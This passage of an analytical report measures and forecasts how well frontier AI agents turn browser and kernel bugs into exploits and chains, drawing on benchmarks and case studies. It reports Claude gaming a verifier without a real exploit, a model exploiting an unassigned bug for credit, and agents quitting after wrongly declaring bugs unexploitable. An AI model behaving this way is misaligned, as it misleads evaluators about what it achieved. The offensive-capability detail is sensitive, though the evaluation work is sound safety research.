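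Several of the public models built primitives from bugs in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, but none did so from bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler. The compiler bugs rarely cause a crash, so an agent may get no sign that it has triggered one. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included six WebAssembly bugs, three compiler bugs and nine from an older set.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic, where they work, ran the Claude models and gave Lee and Brumley the transcripts to verify. But Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. This disagreement probably matters little for the results, because automatic grading leaves little room for generous scoring.

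### The chance of passing each stage

Dividing each column by the one before it gives the chance of passing each stage for a model that has passed the previous one.

| Step | Mythos Preview | The eight public models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Running the patched code | 41 of 41 (100%) | 322 of 328 (98%) |
| Triggering the bug | 37 of 41 (90%) | 135 of 322 (42%) |
| Building primitives inside the sandbox | 35 of 37 (95%) | 54 of 135 (40%) |
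| Getting outside the sandbox | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 54 (4%) |
| Reaching code execution | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0 of 2 |

These rates are approximate, because an agent can earn a flag for a primitive without earning one for triggering the bug.

The public models in the combined column fall into two groups. GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and Haiku triggered 40 bugs between them and built primitives from only three of them. The other four built primitives from more than half of the bugs they triggered, but almost never got past the sandbox.

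The sandbox also stopped Mythos Preview on more bugs than any other step did. Lee and Brumley's table shows that it got outside the sandbox on 60% of the bugs for which it had built primitives inside. In their text, they put this chance at "essentially 1", but they appear to calculate it only from the 21 bugs on which Mythos Preview did get outside, which would guarantee the result.

The rate per run is lower still. Mythos Preview built primitives inside the sandbox in 99 of its 123 runs and got outside the sandbox in 41 of those 99 (41%).

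The run counts also show that success depends heavily on the bug. On the 35 bugs where Mythos Preview built a primitive inside the sandbox at least once, it did so in 99 of 105 runs. It failed in all 18 runs on the other six. If every run had the same 80% chance of success, the expected number of bugs with three failures would be less than one. On the 21 bugs where Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox at least once, it did so in 41 of 63 runs. It failed in all 60 runs on the other 20. If every run had the same chance of escape, it would be expected to fail all three runs on only about 12 bugs.

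GPT-5 showed the same pattern on METR's tasks. More runs on the same V8 bugs helped Mythos Preview only a little. Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of runs by combining the main test with the coached one, and the number of bugs on which the model reached code execution rose from 18 to 21.

### How many turns each stage took

Lee and Brumley describe Mythos Preview's progress as a staircase, but the turn counts in their text and their table don't match.

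| Stage | Text: bugs on which Mythos Preview reached code execution | Table: average over all runs that reached the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Running the patched code | Within about 40 turns | 63 turns |
| Primitives inside the sandbox | First ones within about 40 turns, reading and writing memory by turn 60 | 139 turns |
| Primitives outside the sandbox | Not given | 206 turns |
| Code execution | Between turns 110 and 200 | Not given |

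The choice of runs explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The table includes runs that reached a stage late and never finished, while the text covers only bugs on which Mythos Preview succeeded. Mythos Preview typically reached code execution in two of its three runs on those 18 bugs, so runs that finished probably make up most of the 41 that got outside the sandbox. Yet the average turn at which those 41 runs got outside is later than the latest turn the text gives for finishing. The text's range also starts too high, since Lee and Brumley describe one successful run that took only 94 turns.

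The averages in the table rise by 76 turns and then by 67, so the steps look fairly even. Neither set of numbers supports the text's statement that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before.

Turn counts are only a rough guide to effort. An agent earns a flag only when it submits something for grading, so a late flag may mean it was slow to check its work. Agents took an average of 63 turns just to run code identified in the patch, which suggests they were often slow to check.

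The public models that built primitives inside the sandbox took only somewhat more turns than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 averaged 155 turns, Opus 4.7 161, Sonnet 4.6 172 and GLM 5.1 192, compared with 139 for Mythos Preview. The models differed far more in how often they built primitives at all. The averages cover only successful runs, so they leave out agents that might have succeeded after the 300-turn limit, though Lee and Brumley argue that weak reasoning, not the turn limit, stops most public models.

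### A hard step or a long one?

The results support part of the stepwise view, since a program could verify every stage within one exploit. But Lee and Brumley started every run from scratch, so ExploitBench doesn't measure how much restarting from a saved stage helps. A direct test would give an agent a working primitive and count how often it finishes the exploit.

The ExploitBench results are harder to reconcile with a single time horizon, which is based on the assumption that an agent's chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer. Agents passed some stages easily and failed mostly at one or two others.

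Getting outside the sandbox may simply take longer than the other stages. Nobody has timed people on these stages, but we can roughly estimate their relative lengths from success rates if we assume, as Ord does, that an agent's chance of failure is constant per minute of human work. Mythos Preview built primitives inside the sandbox in 80% of its runs and got outside in 41% of those. Under Ord's assumption, getting outside would take a person about four times as long as everything before it. GPT-5.5's corresponding rates of 25% and 6% imply only about twice as long.

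The time a person needs for a stage doesn't depend on which model attempts it, so a constant hazard doesn't fit both models. This is weak evidence because GPT-5.5 got out of the sandbox in only two runs and may have reached it mainly on the easier bugs. But if the bugs explain the mismatch, success still depends on something other than how long a stage takes a person.

The horizon could still have predicted roughly how often Mythos Preview would finish, though not where it would fail. Mythos Preview reached code execution in between 23% and 36% of its runs, given a median of two successful runs out of three on the 18 bugs where it succeeded. If its horizon was 16 hours, the most that METR's suite could reliably measure at the time, then METR's curve with a β of 0.6 predicts those success rates for tasks of about 31 to 64 hours. That is near the bottom of the plausible range for turning a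 known bug into an exploit. A longer horizon would raise both task lengths in proportion.

Training may matter more than working time at the difficult steps. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, says that learning to go from triggering a V8 bug to full control typically takes years of specialized training and practice. METR's task times exclude that training, so a step that a specialist completes quickly can still be beyond an agent that lacks the knowledge.

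Experts' judgments of difficulty can also mislead. On one bug, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed and rejected as too complex. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model's exploit worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones depended on chance.

Cheng and colleagues describe getting outside the sandbox as a "capability cliff", but Anthropic's models faced an earlier one inside it. All the Anthropic models they tested could reach or trigger the bugs, but only those since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on primitives inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get outside.

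An average score can hide a sharp drop of this kind. Epoch AI's chart of ExploitBench results shows the average share of flags that each model earns. An agent that earned every flag up to the sandbox on all 41 bugs but never escaped it would average nine of the 16 flags, or 56%. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 flags, or 60%, without coaching. Mythos Preview finished 18 exploits, while the hypothetical agent would have finished none despite its similar score.

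### How ExploitBench makes the work easier

An agent on ExploitBench can submit work for grading as often as it likes within its 300 turns, and each time it learns which flags it has earned. It gets no explanation of failures, so it still has to diagnose them. But an agent working on its own would also have to decide what to test and write tests it could trust. The list of flags also gives the agent a rough plan of the exploit, which a developer would normally have to work out. ExploitBench shows what agents can do when they are given good verifiers, but it doesn't test whether they can build them.

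Agents keep the flags they earn in separate submissions, so an agent that reads memory with one script and writes memory with another gets credit for both, even if it can't combine them. The middle-tier counts may therefore overstate how close an agent is to a working exploit. The code-execution count does not have this problem, because a single self-contained script has to carry out the whole exploit.

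Lee and Brumley give the agent the bug and its patch, so it doesn't have to find a bug or choose between several. Some patches also include a test that triggers the bug. But the agent can't abandon a poor bug for a better one, as it could in a real project. Some of its failures may be due to the bug it was given, because Lee and Brumley did not establish that all 41 bugs could lead to code execution.

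An exploit counts as a success if it works on one fixed version of V8. Lee and Brumley leave out the further work needed to make it reliable when the version or the state of memory is uncertain. Each of the 18 successes therefore represents somewhat less work than the 176-hour exploit, and covers only one part of a browser chain.

### Results since May 2026

In September 2026, less than four months after Lee and Brumley's paper, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Under OpenAI's version of the scoring, this means Astra reached code execution on each bug in at least one of five attempts.

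Horizon growth alone would not have predicted such a large jump. In four months, the horizon would double about once at METR's latest rate. With a β of 0.6, that would raise Mythos Preview's 18 bugs to about 24. Astra's two extra attempts per bug probably explain only a little of the difference, because repeated runs on the same bug tend to have the same result.

Other models improved quickly too. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and 70% for Claude Opus 5. Because an agent can earn at most 56% on a bug without escaping the sandbox, Sol must have escaped it on at least 21 of the 41 bugs. FireCompass, a security company, quotes Anthropic's figure of 78% for Claude Mythos 5. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, "substantially outperforms" Opus 5 on ExploitBench, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

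Astra's perfect score partly reflects prior knowledge. OpenAI warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities in training may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given, but recalled a different known bug and used that to execute code. The test for code execution doesn't check which bug an agent used, so Astra got full credit.

Lee and Brumley had considered this risk in May. They saw agents recall general techniques, much as a human researcher would, but could not rule out that some had memorized particular exploits. Changing the memory layout between tests makes copied addresses useless, but it can't stop a model from reusing a method it learned from a published exploit.

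To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a new test set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The agent had to reach code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. Astra scored 39%. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the limits on its runs, including the 300-turn cap.

The drop from 100% to 39% probably overstates the effect of memory. Thirty-nine percent of 20 bugs is 7.8, so the score is presumably an average over attempts, a stricter measure than the best of five. OpenAI also says some of the 20 bugs may not allow code execution under the rules of the test.

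The gap between the OpenAI model and its successor is still large. By METR's formula, going from 11.5% to 39% is equivalent to about 2.7 doublings of the horizon, or almost ten months of growth at the latest rate. Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test and used them in its exploit chains, although OpenAI had supplied a bug for every task.

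## Checking whether more time and computation carry agents further

ExploitBench gave agents at most 300 turns per bug, but a whole chain takes an expert months. A forecaster needs to know whether agents stay productive when they work much longer on steps that depend on one another. If they do, anyone with enough money could build chains before the projected dates by paying for longer runs. If agents stop making progress after the first hour, the dates depend on when better models arrive.

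### ExploitGym with two hours and with six

Of the 898 vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, 185 are in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel and 520 in ordinary open-source programs. For each one, Wang and colleagues give the agent the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. By default they withhold the patch, which Lee and Brumley supplied. The agent succeeds if it uses the assigned bug to run code with privileges it shouldn't have. Another AI agent judges whether it used that bug. When two of the researchers checked 58 runs by hand, one AI judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

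Each model had one two-hour attempt at each bug, with common defenses such as V8's internal sandbox switched off. Wang and colleagues then reran each model's successes with the defenses on.

| Model | Programs (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | Total (898) | Total with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
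| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The last column is the most relevant to exploit chains, because current browsers and phones have their defenses on. Mythos Preview exploited 5% of all the bugs under these conditions, and GPT-5.5 just over 2%. Mythos Preview exploited more of the V8 bugs (17 to three) and GPT-5.5 more of the kernel bugs (eight to three), so someone building a chain could use Mythos Preview for the browser bug and GPT-5.5 for the kernel bug.

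With the sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of the 185 V8 bugs in ExploitGym (9%) and 18 of 41 on ExploitBench (44%). Part of the gap probably comes from the patch and from ExploitBench's three runs per bug. The choice of bugs also matters, because ExploitGym includes many V8 bugs found by automatic testing, and agents exploited these less often than bugs that people had reported. Wang and colleagues also warn that some of their bugs may be impossible to exploit. A success rate on V8 bugs is therefore weak evidence of an agent's ability unless we know how the evaluator picked the bugs.

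Successful runs were short, averaging 55 minutes for Mythos Preview and 50 for GPT-5.5. But Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%, so Wang and colleagues raised the limit to six hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes and leveled off at about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview added exploits fastest in the first hour but was still adding them well after the second hour, with no clear plateau.

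The overlap between models gives a rough idea of how much the extra time helped. In the two-hour runs, the seven models together exploited 190 different bugs. Adding the six-hour runs raises the total to 239. Mythos Preview must account for nearly all of the 49 new bugs, since Opus 4.6 had stopped improving. Some of them may have been exploited more because of a second attempt than because of the longer time limit.

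Not every agent used the time it had. Opus 4.7 exploited fewer bugs than the older Opus 4.6 and spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues read its transcripts and found that, like Gemini 3.1 Pro, it often quit after deciding that the bug was not exploitable. Some of those decisions may have been right, since some of the bugs may be unexploitable.

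Other agents reached the same conclusion and looked for a different bug. Mythos Preview ran unauthorized code on 226 tasks, 69 of them through a bug other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 did so on 210 tasks, 90 of them through another bug. Wang and colleagues don't count exploits of other bugs as successes, because they are measuring exploitation of the assigned bug. Such exploits would count in a real project, and they suggest that an unpromising bug need not end an agent's attempt at a chain.

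OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. GPT-5.5's 120 successes amount to 13%. If the conditions were the same, the increase would correspond to about 2.6 doublings of the horizon on METR's curve, in roughly the time one doubling takes on the latest trend.

### Do stalled agents lack turns or ability?

Lee and Brumley argue that reasoning, rather than the 300-turn limit, holds back the public models on ExploitBench. Agents stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas failed runs should cluster near turn 300 if the limit were the obstacle. Mythos Preview also completed 18 exploits under the same limit, so 300 turns can be enough.

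However, an agent may leave turns unused because it has done everything it can, or because it has wrongly concluded that nothing more will work. Telling these apart requires making the agent continue.

Lee and Brumley's coached test partly examined whether working longer helps, since one of its automatic messages asked agents that had stopped to continue. With coaching, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, and Kimi K2.6 did so on three, up from none. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to eight, though failed connections to the model also ended about three times as many of its runs as without coaching. Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 27 bugs, up from 21, but reached code execution on 16, down from 18. No public model reached code execution with coaching. The test still capped runs at 300 turns and mixed the request to continue with other advice, so it could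 not settle the question.

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, November 2026) reports a more direct test, which ran two open-weight models on the same benchmark with a limit of 2,000 turns. When the agents were allowed to stop on their own, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 97% of its runs and MiMo-V2.6-Pro in 93%. Kang and colleagues then made the agents continue past the point where they had stopped, using both a simple setup and one that managed the agent's memory differently.

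The next table gives the average share of the 16 flags that each model earned over three runs per bug. It covers the 21 bugs on which Mythos Preview had reached code execution in at least one of Lee and Brumley's tests.

| Model | Stops when it chooses | Continues, simple version | Continues, with different memory management |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.3% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 32.4% | 53.3% | 67.0% |

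The extra work also produced some finished exploits. Neither model achieved code execution on any of the 21 bugs when it could stop at will. In the best version, MiMo achieved it on five and DeepSeek on two.

Progress slowed quickly as the runs went on. In the simple version, DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 new flags between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then it was trying to stop on 42% of its turns. Continuing also helped less on harder bugs. DeepSeek gained 2.44 more flags per run by continuing on the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had exploited, compared with 1.20 on the other 20.

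The agents had some ability to judge what they couldn't do. After DeepSeek declared a capability impossible, it went on to achieve it in 11% of cases, compared with 22% in runs on the same bugs where it had made no such declaration. MiMo's rates were 14% and 29%. Such a declaration is therefore some evidence that the capability is beyond the agent, but it is wrong often enough that evaluators shouldn't end an evaluation because of it.

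Both sides are partly right. Lee and Brumley are right that the turn limit did not end most failed runs, and that ability matters more than persistence. On the same 21 bugs, Mythos Preview earned 91% of the flags in 300 coached turns, well above MiMo's share in 2,000. The comparison is biased toward Mythos Preview because Kang and colleagues chose the bugs based on its successes, but MiMo still failed to finish 16 of them. Kang and colleagues are right that unused turns don't show that an agent has reached its limit, since MiMo's score doubled with no change to the model. When an agent decides when to stop, its score is best read as a minimum.

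The study covers only two models and one kind of target, and it is unclear whether stronger models would gain as much. Kang and colleagues calculate that GPT-5.5 earned 59% of the flags on these 21 bugs in its coached runs, less than MiMo's 67%, but GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns and might have regained the lead with 2,000. MiMo's long runs were still much cheaper, at about $15 each, compared with an average of $67 for GPT-5.5's coached runs over the whole benchmark.

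Continuing a run seems to help more than starting over. Doubling the number of fresh runs gave Mythos Preview only three more finished exploits. A continued run keeps the agent's files and everything it has learned about the bug. The difference is some of the first evidence that saved progress matters in exploit development, as the stepwise view predicts, though it comes from different models.

### What a larger token budget buys

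Evaluators who limit tokens instead of turns have found similar gains on security tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular report in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models released since November 2025 can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

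AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In its hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On METR's curve, with a β of 0.6, that difference equals about 3.5 doublings of the horizon, or a little over a year at 3.6 months per doubling. Testing with the smaller budget could therefore make a forecaster's predicted date about a year later.

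Money is unlikely to be the limit for a serious buyer. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. A thousand times as many tokens would cost about $10,000, roughly a third of Ablon and Bogart's estimate of the labor cost of one exploit. But nobody has shown that the logarithmic trend continues that far, and the falling returns in Kang and colleagues' runs are a reason to doubt that it does.

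Larger token budgets seem to help much less on software engineering tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026), compared seven benchmarks. All ten models tested on short security challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points, though this was a narrower test because the limit less than doubled. Over 90% of the unsolved runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended with tokens left because the model kept giving much the same answer.

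This difference makes it harder to use METR's software horizon to predict exploit development. Unlike the capped security horizons, the software horizon may already be close to what a model can achieve with any budget.

Anyone running an agent also has to choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs with a tenth of the budget each. On the two software benchmarks, the ten short runs overtook the long one only near the largest budgets, and then by three to six points. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did worse with it on one of the benchmarks. No one has published the same comparison for exploit development. If the pattern holds there, someone who wants a first success should let a strong agent work for a long time before starting many fresh attempts.

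### Long attacks on simulated networks

The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on it. With ten million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

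The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps account for only about six of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole task. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten, so counting steps makes the agent look closer to finishing than it was.

Later models completed The Last Ones. According to AISI, GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten attempts and the newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer one had leveled off at a high score.

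The Last Ones would take a human an estimated 14 hours, so it can be used to roughly check METR's horizon on long tasks whose steps depend on each other. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 implies a 47% chance of finishing a 14-hour task, or 30% at the low end of METR's error bar, but no model finished the range before Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos Preview's 60% success rate implies a horizon of about 22 hours, which is plausible for a model at the limit of what METR's suite could measure. METR's horizon was therefore too optimistic for Opus 4.6 and about right for the newer Mythos Preview, though ten attempts on a single task are very little evidence.

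AISI built its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so the results don't show what the public versions will do.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. These are elapsed hours, not horizons, but they show an agent making useful progress for almost two days, whereas in May Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress on ExploitGym after half an hour.

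The models also formed hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before.

Zero Energy is easier than a real company network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists AISI's caveats that no security team was watching, the network was smaller than most companies', and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the result is difficult to convert into a task horizon.

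### Why a network intrusion is not an exploit chain

Both kinds of attack are long, and their later steps depend on earlier ones. But the average step in The Last Ones would take an expert only 26 minutes, while a single exploit in a chain may take 176 hours, with stages that last for days. The range tests whether an agent can keep track of a long plan made of short steps, but it is a much weaker test of whether the agent can get through one very long or very difficult step.

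A network intruder can often go around an obstacle, for instance by trying another computer or another stolen password, but someone building a browser exploit chain can't go around the sandbox this way.

Progress is also easier to keep in a network intrusion than in exploit development. A stolen password usually works until someone changes it, and the intruder can check it by logging in. An exploit primitive that has passed its test offers less assurance that it will keep working.

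The ranges have no security team, which makes a simulated intrusion unrealistic because a real one might set off alarms. This weakness matters less for exploit chains, since a developer can work on them unobserved.

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests come closer to exploit development. They use real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some require a zero-day. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the two OpenAI models had the following success rates.

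| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol's success rate barely changed across the three lower levels. Below the elite level, expert difficulty ratings were therefore a poor guide to where these agents would fail. Neither agent solved any elite challenges.

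## Comparing the projection with chains agents have built

The projection based on METR's latest figures gives an agent a 50% chance of building a whole exploit chain in June 2028. But agents have helped build chains against current browsers since at least April 2026. In some cases a person guided the agent throughout, and in others some of the browser's defenses were off, so the strength of the evidence against the projection varies widely from case to case.

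### March and April 2026

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could barely exploit a browser's JavaScript engine. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., 2026) describes a test in which the model was given bugs it had found in Firefox, inputs that triggered them, and a verifier that checked whether its exploit worked. The target was the engine on its own, with some of the browser's security features removed. In about 350 attempts, with varied hints about which code to look at, the model turned a bug into an exploit in two cases. Five other Claude models never succeeded. The team had to fix the verifier several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass it without a real exploit.

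Opus 4.6 was much better at finding bugs. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026), by the same team, reports that the model found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude was not yet building full chains. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had written a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser and operating system sandboxes with all the usual defenses on. The team did not name the browser because the bugs were still unpatched. They released digital fingerprints of their unpublished reports and exploits, which will let outsiders check later that the documents existed in April.

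It is unclear how much of this chain the model built alone. Carlini and colleagues write that for several browsers the model found the primitives it needed and joined them without help. They then "worked with" the model to make the results more severe. In one case this meant adding a sandbox escape and a further exploit, so that a web page could write to the operating system's kernel. Elsewhere they describe a browser sandbox escape as autonomous. If people suggested adding the later stages, the chain counts as assisted under the definition used here.

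In other results from the same tests, Mythos Preview worked without help after the first prompt. It took several hours to find a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system and use it to take full control of a server. A security company had already got Opus 4.6 to exploit that bug, but only with human guidance. Mythos Preview also built nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four Linux bugs to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. These Linux exploits don't meet the forecast's target because the attacker must already be running code on the machine.

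Eight days after the Mythos Preview announcement, Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) described a chain built with the weaker Opus 4.6. The chain targeted the copy of Chrome inside the chat application Discord. That copy was nine major versions out of date and had no outer sandbox around Discord's main window, so two known bugs were enough. The work took a week, $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of a researcher's time.

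The researcher decided when to abandon an approach but never used the debugger or explained exploitation to the model. Over 22 sessions, Opus 4.6 tried 27 approaches that failed. The researcher eventually told it which bug to work on and picked the second bug. A Safari chain built with GPT-5.4 in the same month needed similar guidance. In Security Boulevard's *Hacking Safari with GPT 5.4* (2026), the chain's builder says that steering the model required knowing which paths were actually exploitable.

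### May to August 2026

By early June, three part-time researchers at the security company Calif had built a reliable five-bug Chrome exploit chain on Windows. They say in *Journey to Root, Episode I* that it took three months with help from Gemini, Claude and Codex. The chain also falls short of the forecast's target because it ends in the graphics process, which has more privileges than the rendering process but is still restricted.

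Calif's account is unusually clear about where people were needed. The researchers had Claude work alone on adapting the exploit from the standalone engine to the full browser, and it tried many strategies without finding the idea it needed. After they gave it one short hint, it solved the problem immediately. Claude and Codex needed very little guidance to make the exploit reliable, a tedious job that can take human developers a long time.

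In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos Preview on recently patched bugs with no human help during the runs. It built working exploits from eight of 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine in about 12 hours. On Windows, without source code, it turned eight of 21 kernel patches into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, at a total cost of $15,700. Xiao and colleagues call the Windows results full chains because each joins several primitives, but they don't say that each used more than one bug.

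In July, Pedhapati, who had built the Discord chain, repeated the experiment with newer models and a recent version of Chrome. Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra finished in three days for $1,597 with only "limited nudges". Pedhapati supplied the source code, pointed the models to security fixes, and set three stages modeled on ExploitBench. Sol Ultra's three bugs were all in V8, and none allowed an escape from Chrome's outer sandbox. That sandbox was presumably off, because the exploit launched another program. Two other agents, Grok 4.5 and a cheaper setting of Sol, got stuck outside the V8 sandbox before they had full memory access, and Pedhapati stopped them.

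XBOW's chain, built from August 2 to August 7, used three zero-days to get past both of Chrome's sandboxes. Google paid XBOW $250,000, the first reward of that size under rules introduced in April. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) explains that XBOW split the work into parallel campaigns with narrower goals instead of asking one agent to build the whole exploit. The agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts, according to The Hacker News. People chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to join.

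The six days cost about $40,000 in model fees and followed months of other work. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January and took two months to build its first Chrome chain.

Epoch AI has also reported Firefox exploits built with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practice cyber tasks, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench comparison, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better.

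### Anthropic's five chains and the missing phone takeover

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model built over several months. Only the Chrome attack clearly meets the forecast's target. It started from a web page, used four bugs and ran code outside the sandbox on a standard Mac.

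The other four attacks had different results. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), the Safari attack let a website read data from other sites where the user was signed in, the Windows attack crashed a server, and the Linux attack took full control of a server over the network. The article lists only one public identifier each for the Windows and Linux attacks, so they may not be exploit chains in the sense used here.

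Of these cases, the Android attack comes closest to a mobile chain. It copied files from a locked phone, a Pixel 9 in the test described by Ticong, but required a USB connection. Carlini and colleagues also mention firmware bugs that let them take full control of smartphones, but don't say how an attacker would reach the bugs. None of these accounts describes an agent taking over a phone from a web page or a message.

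Anthropic says the five attacks needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". The Hacker News points out that the company doesn't break down what people did at each step. The Chrome chain is therefore the best candidate for a fully autonomous exploit chain, but outsiders can't confirm that it was one.

### The cases side by side

The first table compares what the agents had to work with.

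| Case | What the agent was given | Bugs used | Defenses | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Firefox engine (March) | Known bugs, crashing inputs, verifier | 1 | Reduced | Hints in the prompt |
| Mythos Preview, unnamed browser (April) | A target to search | 4 | On | Apparently in adding later stages |
| Opus 4.6, Discord's Chrome (April) | Known bugs and their patches | 2 | No outer sandbox | About 20 hours |
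| Several models, Chrome (June) | Material chosen by researchers | 5 | On, but ends in a restricted process | Steering throughout |
| Mythos Preview, Windows kernel (June) | Known bugs, patches, no source code | At least 1 | On | None during runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, Chrome (July) | Source code, security fixes, three stages | 3 | Outer sandbox apparently off | Limited nudges |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Chrome (August) | Targets and context | 3 | On | Choosing targets and joining pieces |
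| Unreleased Claude model, Chrome (October) | An initial prompt | 4 | On | "Little" |

The second gives the time and cost, with a dash where there is no figure to compare.

| Case | Elapsed time | Model fees | Stated human equivalent | Model's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Firefox engine | — | — | — | About 12 hours |
| Mythos Preview, unnamed browser | — | — | — | At least 16 hours |
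| Opus 4.6, Discord's Chrome | One week | $2,283 | Weeks | About 12 hours |
| Several models, Chrome | Three months, part-time | — | Six months to a year at a top firm | Several models |
| Mythos Preview, Windows kernel | — | About $2,000 per exploit | Weeks | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, Chrome | Three days | $1,597 | — | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Chrome | Six days | About $40,000 | Four people for six to nine months | — |
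| Unreleased Claude model, Chrome | Within a few months | — | — | — |

Carlini and colleagues do not estimate how long the four-bug chain would have taken a human. They say only that Mythos Preview took hours to write some exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

### The projection as it stood in April 2026

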